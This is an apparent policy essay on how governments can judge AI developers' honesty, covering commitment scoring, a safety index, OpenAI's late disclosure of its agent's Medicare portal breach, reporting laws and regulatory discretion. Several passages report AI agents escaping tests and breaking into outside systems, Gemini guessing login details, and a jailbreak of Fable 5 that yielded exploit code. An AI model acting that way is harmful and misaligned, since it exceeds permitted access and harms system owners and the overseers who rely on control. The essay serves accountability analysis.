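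The researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies that had signed, for a total of 480 judgments. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for that promise as both 17 and 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit 17.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

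The study is better understood as a measure of how much companies disclose than of whether they kept their promises. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven, publish nothing and score zero. Security is the clearest example, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses.

A high score can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce them. The researchers also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when they were doing something that contradicted those steps. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research in the year it disbanded its alignment team, but lost a separate point for not showing that it empowered its trust and safety staff.

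The judgments were also less certain than the percentages suggest. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items (about 76 percent). Roughly half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague promises, such as a commitment to "protecting children". They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

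The Future of Life Institute publishes a safety index of AI companies, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. Its staff used public documents, news reports and a questionnaire to gather evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged the grades.

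| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The index covers conduct as well as promises, and it can draw on journalism that is unflattering to companies. But its grades depend on the judgment of a few people, who could weight the evidence as they liked and whose individual grades are confidential. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in its press release that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral, the French developer that came last, had not answered the questionnaire, and it told AFP that the method did not suit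 companies that let anyone download their models (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

The institute admits a more basic weakness in its index: it cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. That is reasonable for a report card, but it makes the index nearly useless for detecting dishonesty, because a company that lied skillfully about its testing would get a better grade than one that admitted its tests were poor.

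The index also did not predict a containment failure at OpenAI. Evidence collection ended on June 3, and the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a wide range of tests. Within weeks, OpenAI's models had broken out of one of those tests. The grade reflected how thoroughly OpenAI looked for dangerous abilities, but the failure was in containing the models during testing.

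### The advantage of promising nothing

Counting broken promises can favor companies that promise less, because a company that promises nothing can't break its word. OpenAI appears four times in the table of promises and DeepSeek not at all, though DeepSeek has no published safety framework. OpenAI would have had no dispute over missing risk tiers if it had never mentioned tiers. If regulators hold broken promises against a company, its lawyers will advise it to promise less, or to use vague wording like xAI's "may utilize". SB 53 strengthens that incentive, since breaking a specific promise can now lead to a fine.

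Companies gain less by promising nothing if they are graded on missing commitments as well as broken ones. The safety index gives DeepSeek and Mistral an F for their frameworks, while Anthropic, despite its withdrawn pledge, gets a B-, the highest grade in that category. This works for judging how well a company manages risk, but less well for judging honesty, because a company that has promised nothing has not deceived anybody, and a regulator would have to treat that part of its record as blank.

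A legislature can also require companies to publish a safety policy. A company covered by SB 53 cannot avoid scrutiny by having no policy, though it can still write a vague one. ARI proposes that the government set the standards itself, with developers advising. A company's own promises would then matter less, and its compliance with common rules more.

The objection also leaves out what companies gain by making promises. The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues, and they let companies present themselves as responsible while governments decided whether to regulate. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. Unlike a company that promised nothing, one that accepted people's trust and did not do what it promised has let down those who relied on its word.

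The objection is strongest when a company has announced its change of mind. If Anthropic lost as much standing for publishing a weaker policy as OpenAI did for failing to deliver computing power that nobody outside the company could measure, other developers would learn to leave their policies unchanged and quietly ignore them. Drug companies raised a similar worry with the FDA about confessing to fraud. A fair count would treat an announced retreat more leniently than a hidden one, even when the retreat makes the public less safe. After February 2026, governments and competitors at least knew that they could no longer rely on Anthropic to stop if others did not.

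## What OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach

A developer's record includes whether it keeps its promises, and also whether and how quickly it tells governments about its own failures. The best-documented case of such a disclosure comes from Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew by mid-August but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until September 10. Australian law did not require it to report the breach, and nobody else had noticed. But after OpenAI knew about the breach and before it reported it, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, who says Altman did not mention it.

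### Who knew, and when

On November 23 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, built a timeline from them, which supplies most of the dates below. (Dates are Australian, so some American reports are a day earlier.)

| Date in 2026 | Event |
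|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| September 1 | Altman meets Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff read the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
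| September 17 | They brief Gallagher's senior advisers |
| September 19 | The offices of the prime minister and Marles learn of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| September 29 | OpenAI apologizes |
| October 6 | An OpenAI executive appears before a parliamentary committee |

The date of Altman's meeting comes from Stoian (2026), in *Ironia OpenAI*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian.

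During an internal training and evaluation exercise, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data.

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. This monitoring failure mostly reflects on the company's competence. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, which bears on its candor.

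The government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of delay, between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office learning of the breach. OpenAI had written to an address for public tip-offs about security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The agency initially rated the incident as "low" in impact. OpenAI could have shortened the delay by calling a minister or the intelligence agency, but its email did offer a briefing and supporting evidence.

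Officials also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. On September 18, one of Gallagher's staff asked whether OpenAI might announce it, since the company had just disclosed six incidents overseas. The agency's security chief texted that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. OpenAI's public silence in the following days is therefore poor evidence that it was hiding something. Albanese revealed the breach after telling Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*).

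### OpenAI's explanation

Altman declined to appear before the committee on October 6 and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, instead. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon began with an apology. He told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

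When asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He accepted that this was a mistake. He said OpenAI now sends a notice before it fully understands an incident, and that it had told New South Wales about a more recent hack within 48 hours.

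OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It discovered the breach itself, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, and reported it voluntarily. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then the company had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of similar incidents and said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. Outsiders cannot check that figure, but a company trying to hide its incidents would be unlikely to pay for such a search.

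OpenAI has also said consistently that it found no evidence of access to patient records. It was less consistent about credentials (passwords, keys and other data that let someone into a system). In the September 10 email, it wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Less than three weeks later, it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI wrote in the apology that the model had retrieved credentials.

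By then the earlier version had reached the government, and a September 18 briefing for Gallagher stated that there was no evidence of access to credentials. OpenAI may have learned more after it sent the email. If so, it spent 29 days establishing the facts and still got an important one wrong, and an early warning followed by corrections would have served Australia better.

On October 8 Stoian reported, again citing the Guardian, that an AI system had drafted the September 10 email and that people had reviewed and sent it. That is not dishonest, although a careful reviewer might have sent it to a better address. The committee had asked about AI drafting at the hearing, and the answer given there matters more than the drafting, because knowingly misleading an Australian parliamentary committee can be a contempt of parliament. An executive who did not know how his colleagues had written the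 email could have given a wrong answer innocently. The published reports do not establish that anyone at OpenAI knowingly gave a false answer.

### Applying the candor test

The FCC's test for lack of candor has four parts: duty, materiality, omission and intent. Australia does not license AI developers, so the test has no legal force there, but it helps separate what OpenAI did wrong from what critics suspect.

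The weakest part of the case is that OpenAI had a duty to report the breach. Unlike RKO, it had no application pending in Australia and no 30-day reporting rule to follow. "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models," Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. Even under the FCC's rule, a company that learned of the breach on August 12 and reported it on September 10 would have met the outer deadline with a day to spare. But that rule was for paperwork, and the owner of a vulnerable server needs to know much sooner.

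OpenAI wanted things from Australia. It is involved in building a large data center outside Sydney, and Marles had gone to California to discuss working with AI companies on their models. This put OpenAI in a position somewhat like a license applicant's, though only in a moral sense.

Materiality is easier to show. A minister discussing cooperation on advanced AI models would want to know that one of them had recently got into his government's systems. Once ministers knew, they set up a task force and began reviewing the government's own security. Officials did tell Gallagher that the breach had no regulatory implications, but they were judging the damage to one portal. The breach mattered more for what it implied about OpenAI's control of its agents.

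The most serious omission was at the September 1 meeting. The evidence for it is Marles's account, which Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays from the Guardian. No transcript is public, so nobody outside the meeting can tell whether Altman only failed to mention the breach or said something about safety that was misleading without it. A court that followed the RKO ruling would treat a misleading statement as much worse.

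Intent is the hardest element to prove. OpenAI had several motives for silence because it was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, preparing to release GPT-6 Astra and seeking Australian partnerships. But a company determined to deceive Australia would not have sent the email. On the evidence, OpenAI more likely put off an embarrassing conversation than meant to avoid it forever.

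If Altman knew about the breach on September 1, his silence looks deliberate. If he did not, news that an OpenAI model had entered a foreign government's system had failed to reach the chief executive in about three weeks, even though the company was already in trouble over Hugging Face. The nuclear commission's rule against abdicating knowledge was meant for that kind of failure. OpenAI's internal messages would probably show whether he knew.

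The Australian documents and OpenAI's own admissions prove the breach, the delay and the poor choice of address, but not that Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles, that anyone intended to deceive the government, or that OpenAI broke Australian law. Government sources thought a violation unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language report based on Australian coverage.

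### How other incidents came to light

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to announce it, on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI could not have disclosed their role before then, so the late discovery reflects on its monitoring more than its honesty.

OpenAI's handling of an incident in Germany looks worse. Its officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face, according to a Reuters story published by Citizen Digital as *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters reported it. The company said that it needed to disclose more and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. The lack of a standard explains some uncertainty about what to publish,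 but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owner that its agent has misused the site.

Anthropic was the first to disclose its own incidents, announcing on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during tests, the earliest in April. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models' activity. If that review uncovered the breaches, the company went public within about two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement but had missed the earliest breach for about three months. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic did not name the three organizations, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how soon it told them.

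*OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP report on the hearing in The Straits Times, adds that Google's consumer model, Gemini, hacked multiple systems by guessing login details. Gemini was already in public use. To judge Google's candor, a regulator would need to know when Google found out and when it told the owners of those systems.

*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August pressing the two companies to explain how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reported on OpenAI's reply on September 2, three weeks after the company learned of the Medicare breach. An investigator would assess OpenAI's candor toward Congress by comparing what the letters asked with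 what the reply disclosed.

### What developers must tell governments

It is a crime to knowingly make a material false statement to a US federal agency, and this has always applied to people who work for AI companies. The newer laws also require developers to disclose some information without being asked.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only deaths and injuries from a loss of control or the theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted,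 since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and it forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. In the dispute over its missing risk tiers, OpenAI has said publicly that it is confident it complies. That statement could itself be a violation if OpenAI had no reasonable basis for its confidence.

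The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines than SB 53. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Negligence is enough, as carelessness is under the nuclear commission's rule on accurate information. Constantin reports that since August the European Commission has also been able to order a model off the European market.

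Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission without being asked. But the Act defines serious incidents mainly by harm, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Like California's rule, this definition could exclude cases where an agent enters a government system but does little damage, even though such an incident may be an early warning that the developer's controls do not work.

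Australia could close that gap with an AI safety bill. The Insider reported that the government planned to introduce it by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. The new laws may require companies to report security breaches involving their products, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Ministers were also considering criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain offenses. They had not settled what would count as negligence or how to enforce the law across borders, according to Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese report.

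Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said companies should report incidents promptly, fully and to the right people, and that OpenAI had not done so. Lawmakers could make these requirements law by setting a deadline that starts when a company's staff first record an incident, listing the facts a report must include and naming the government office that should receive it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. It would suit them, because a company that follows a clear rule is harder to criticize, and its rivals have to follow it too.

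### Punishing the companies that report

Australia knows about the Medicare breach because OpenAI searched its records and sent an email. If the main result for OpenAI is lawsuits, lost contracts and a mark against it when it applies for a license, other developers may decide not to report what they find. They may even decide not to review their old test runs, so that they have nothing to report.

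Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government fines a company $10 million for a breach whether or not the company reports it, and has a 5 percent chance of discovering an unreported breach. Reporting then costs the company $10 million, while silence costs it $500,000 on average. To make silence the worse choice, the government would have to fine companies more than $200 million for hidden breaches it discovers. If it also cuts the fine for self-reported breaches to $1 million, the fine for hidden ones only has to exceed $20 million. The example leaves out damage to reputation, which can discourage reporting, and whistleblowers, who make silence riskier.

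American aviation already works partly this way. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a flight rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to a NASA program within ten days, as long as the violation did not involve a crime or an accident. The authorities can still record the violation. A similar rule for AI developers would have given OpenAI a strong reason to write to Australia in August.

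A regulator should give a developer credit for reporting a breach when judging the developer's honesty, but not when judging its competence. An agent breaking into a government portal is evidence of weak controls no matter who discovers it. The developer's admission is evidence of how far the regulator can rely on the developer's later reports. In Victoria, the casino regulator counted Crown's reporting of its own breaches in the company's favor without treating the breaches as harmless.

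A developer should get less credit the longer it waits to disclose an incident. OpenAI would then get much more credit for telling New South Wales within 48 hours than for the Medicare email, and little or none for the German incident if it did not tell the people affected before Reuters published. Credit should not depend on the number of reports, because the developer that searches hardest will report the most. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organizations could mean that its agents misbehave unusually often, that it has looked unusually carefully, or both.

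Criticism does not seem to have made OpenAI more secretive so far. It gave its 48-hour notice after days of hostile coverage in Australia and a public apology. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and could expect another late report to go very badly. A smaller developer that nobody is watching might instead learn to keep incidents quiet, and its silence would look the same as having no incidents to report.

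A reporting rule also has to tolerate honest mistakes in early notices. If a regulator had punished OpenAI for the sentence about credentials as harshly as for a lie, developers' lawyers would advise waiting until an investigation was complete, which is the mistake OpenAI says it made. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a short preliminary notice within a few days and prompt corrections afterward. Developers would then have no excuse for delay, and a regulator could judge a developer's candor by how quickly it corrected its mistakes.

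## When permission depends on the government's opinion of the company

The strongest objection to judging applicants as well as products is that officials who can reward a company for honesty can also reward it for loyalty. Character is hard to define, so an official can punish a critic by calling it untrustworthy, or help a friend by deciding that an old offense no longer matters. Two American disputes show how serious this objection is. Since 2023, Democrats and Republicans have accused each other of using broadcast licenses against unfriendly news organizations. In June 2026, the government held back new AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing any standard for doing so.

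### The petition against Fox 29

In July 2023 the Media and Democracy Project, a nonprofit that campaigns about journalism, asked the FCC not to renew the license of WTXF, the Fox-owned station in Philadelphia. Fox had recently paid $787 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion Voting Systems over false claims Fox News aired about the 2020 election. The petitioners argued that the case showed Rupert and Lachlan Murdoch lacked the "character" to hold a license, according to TheWrap's *Outgoing FCC Chair Warns Agency Should Not Be ‘President’s Free Speech Police’*. Their allies included Preston Padden, who had helped Rupert Murdoch launch the Fox network and then became his chief Washington lobbyist, as Connecticut Public (2025) reported.

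The petitioners had better evidence than most people who complain to the FCC about the news, because a judge had found that Fox broadcast false statements. But their case was a poor fit for the FCC's character policy, which covers deceiving the agency, breaking its rules, felonies and a few other kinds of misconduct, but not defamation. Fox also settled before a jury could decide whether anyone there had known the statements were false. And Fox News is a cable channel, which needs no broadcast license, although the petitioners said Fox had repeated the claims on the Philadelphia station (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *FCC allows for public comment on petition*, 2023). Fox told the FCC that taking the station off the air would be "fundamentally incompatible with the First Amendment" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Fox Corp. asks the FCC to dismiss a petition*, 2023).

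Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who then chaired the FCC, could have dismissed the petition on those grounds within weeks. Instead the agency took the rare step of inviting public comment, received about 200 comments and left the matter open until after the 2024 election. The Desk (2025) reported that Fox 29 ran for two years on a temporary extension of its old license.

On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump took office, Rosenworcel dismissed the petition and three complaints from the Center for American Rights, a law firm that had accused other networks of favoring Kamala Harris. According to TV Tech's *FCC’s Rosenworcel Takes Parting Swipe at Incoming Trump Administration Over First Amendment*, the firm accused ABC's Philadelphia station of distorting the news in a presidential debate and CBS's New York station of distorting it by editing an interview with Harris. The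 third complaint was that NBC's New York station had put Harris on "Saturday Night Live" shortly before the election. Rosenworcel said the petition and complaints were all attempts to get the FCC to punish stations for their content, and that the agency "should not be the President's speech police" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Padden and the Media and Democracy Project objected that their petition was different because it relied on court findings. In February 2025 they appealed to the full commission, calling the dismissal "politically manipulated" and claiming that Rosenworcel had meant it to lend "a patina of impartiality" to the dismissal of the other three (Communications Daily's *Media and Democracy Project Appeals Dismissal of WTXF Petition* (2025)). They were right that a judge's finding is better evidence than a viewer's complaint about editing. But Rosenworcel could apply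 her rule to friends and opponents alike without having to decide who was honest.

Brendan Carr, whom Trump made chairman, revived the complaints against the ABC, CBS and NBC stations and left the Fox petition dismissed. Carr (2025) defended these decisions in letters to three House Democrats. He wrote that his predecessors had invited comment on the Fox petition but dismissed the CBS complaint without doing so, and that inviting comment on the CBS complaint therefore treated the two alike. He added that the Fox petition had failed to meet basic pleading requirements and concerned a separate cable channel.

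Carr had a fair point about the comment period, but it does not explain why the FCC had still not answered the Fox appeal in November 2025, when Padden wrote to urge it to, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In his letters, Carr also accused the previous FCC of failing to act on hundreds of routine license renewals for Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster, from 2021 to 2024. If he is right, officials of both parties have abused this power, which is a reason to worry about the power itself.

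### Calling in ABC's licenses

The FCC went much further in 2026. In February it opened an investigation of ABC's talk show "The View" under the rule that gives rival candidates equal airtime. In March Carr threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). On April 28 the FCC ordered the eight stations owned by Disney, ABC's parent, to apply for license renewal within a month. Their licenses were due for renewal between 2028 and 2031, and the agency had not demanded an early renewal in more than fifty years.

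The FCC said it had been investigating whether Disney's diversity policies led the stations to discriminate by race or sex in hiring, pay and promotion. TV Tech's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in ABC License Renewals* (2026) reports that the agency also said early renewal would let it check whether the stations were serving the public interest. Bloomberg Government's *FCC’s Carr Says ABC License Review Tied to Discrimination* (2026) quotes Carr telling reporters that Disney had "created racially segregated spaces." Government lawyers later argued that Disney had not answered the FCC's questions adequately. These are proper subjects for a license review, since breaking the FCC's own rules counts against a licensee under every version of its character policy, and RKO lost its Boston station for withholding information.

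Critics thought the real reason for the order was Jimmy Kimmel, an ABC late-night host who had often mocked the president. The day before the order, Trump had attacked a Kimmel skit about the First Lady. In July, ABC streamed a presidential address online instead of broadcasting it, and Carr said the FCC might weigh that choice when deciding on the renewals. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) urged the agency to reject petitions against the stations from conservative groups that accused ABC of bias. Disney sued in August.

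On November 25 Loren AliKhan, a federal judge in Washington, barred the FCC from continuing the early renewals while the lawsuit proceeds. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation, and cited at least 11 occasions on which Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take away ABC's licenses, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*. Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr’s War On ABC* (2026) quotes her as saying that the FCC's choice of the "harshest" tool available supported her "finding of pretext". The FCC had conceded in a brief that it could have ordered a hearing in other ways.

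Her ruling is preliminary. The FCC called it "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law", and Carr said the agency would appeal (Butts 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). Carr had argued earlier that the FCC had made no decision on the renewals and that Disney was suing "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (Hearn 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*).

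Waiting for a decision was a problem because the review was already affecting what ABC broadcast, though no station had lost its license. No candidate for office had appeared on "The View" since the February investigation began, according to a Disney declaration that the judge cited. Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* reported that ABC also put Kimmel's interview with the candidate James Talarico on YouTube instead of airing it.

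The FCC did all this without invoking its character policy. It had narrowed that policy in 1986, but officials still had the discrimination rules, the public interest standard and the power to call in a license early. This evidence suggests that barring regulators from considering character would not stop a determined official.

### Why Commerce stopped Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department directed the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

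Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. The government learned of their report after the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given no specific details of their security concern in the letter and had described the evidence only verbally.

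Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, and a regulator would want to repeat them. But the claim is specific enough to check, and if correct, the Amazon report gave no reason to treat Fable 5 differently from models already on sale.

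The government lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger that a controlled product will reach the wrong people) and that suitable safeguards were in place. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

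By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and computing power for government research. The classifier addressed the flaw that had caused the suspension, but the promises went well beyond that flaw to the company's future conduct toward the government. Commerce had said it was testing the product's risks, but in practice it was also settling terms with the applicant.

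### The request to OpenAI

On June 25 Axios reported that the White House's cyber and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the offices acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

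Nobody published a definition of "Mythos-like" or of an adequate safeguard. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and the first group had about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House chose the partners, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* (University of Georgia). OpenAI complied but said this was not how it wanted to release models.

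The limits lasted about two weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. When Axios reported that the company had received a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

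That is legally true, since the executive order the president signed on June 2 ruled out mandatory licensing, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened. Two weeks before the request to OpenAI, Commerce had forced OpenAI's closest competitor to take its best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as something more.

### Favoritism or improvisation

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls these "relationship-based policy determinations". He argues that the government responded very differently to GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 although the two models had similar abilities, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after it fell out with the Department of War. He also criticizes the government for not explaining why it lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safe.

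Sexton's complaint about the lack of explanation is largely fair. Lutnick gave a general reason, but the public learned from Anthropic what had changed. The evidence of favoritism is weaker. Sexton raises the motive as a question, and his memo leaves out GPT-5.6, which the administration restricted less than two weeks after Fable 5. If officials had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, they would have had no reason to restrict its main rival.

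OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept some customers, while Anthropic got an order three days after its launch and lost them all. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had let officials preview its model and the Amazon report reached the government only after Fable 5 was public. But Anthropic says it also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the different treatment came from the evidence, the timing or officials' opinions of the companies.

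Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI strategy, thinks the problem was confusion more than bias. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written while GPT-5.6 was still restricted, he says the executive order had in effect created a licensing system, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. He was about to join OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the matter. He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. That was wrong, since both companies' models were on general release by July 9. But the administration approved them quickly and without publishing the standard he thought it needed, which supports his main point.

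Ball's explanation is more charitable than Sexton's, but the effect on a company may be much the same. Officials who do not know what they require will tend to be satisfied by people they already trust, so a company with better connections will do better even when nobody intends to favor it.

### Whether better procedure would have changed the outcome

The usual protections against this kind of power are explicit criteria, published findings and a right to go to court. They would have helped in different ways in the four disputes.

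Explicit criteria would have mattered most for Fox 29. The FCC already had a written list of the misconduct it counted. If it had applied that list when the petition arrived, it would probably have renewed the license without a long delay, and Carr would not have had his precedent for reopening the CBS complaint.

In the ABC case, the court stopped the FCC, but only after ABC had spent almost seven months choosing its guests with the FCC in mind. It also helped that the FCC had published its reasons, because the judge could compare its explanation, which was based on discrimination, with the timing of the order and the severity of the method, and decide that the explanation did not fit.

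Published findings might well have changed the outcome for Fable 5. Commerce would have had to say what the Amazon technique let an attacker do with Fable 5 that other models did not allow, and Anthropic's tests suggest that this would have been hard. Officials might then have asked for the new classifier while leaving the model on sale. A lawsuit would have been much less useful. The suspension lasted only 18 days. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so Anthropic would probably have needed a constitutional claim like ABC's. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so a company that wins in court a year later has already missed that chance.

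With criteria, OpenAI would have known what to prepare for GPT-5.6, but testing would still have taken time, and the delay might have been about the same. OpenAI also had no order to appeal. AliKhan's ruling had a similar limit. ABC asked her to forbid informal threats as well as formal proceedings, but she declined to forbid the threats because ABC had not said what they might be.

Skeptics can therefore argue that procedure only makes discretionary decisions look rule-bound. The FCC's action against ABC was based on a real rule and included a written order, filing deadlines and a public comment period, but a judge still concluded that it was probably retaliation. Officials who follow every step can still choose whom to investigate, when to begin and how strictly to read a rule. Sexton, who wants Congress to make vetting mandatory, accepts that future administrations "could weaponize their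 authority over AI releases for reasons other than safety". Having private auditors do the vetting, which he and Ball both consider, would still leave the government to decide which auditors to approve.

The ABC case is also evidence against the skeptics, since the judge could use the written order and the stated reasons to expose the pretext. But she had unusually good evidence of motive, and a more discreet chairman with the same motive might have won. Carr had said after the order, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should", and the president had made his wishes public for years.

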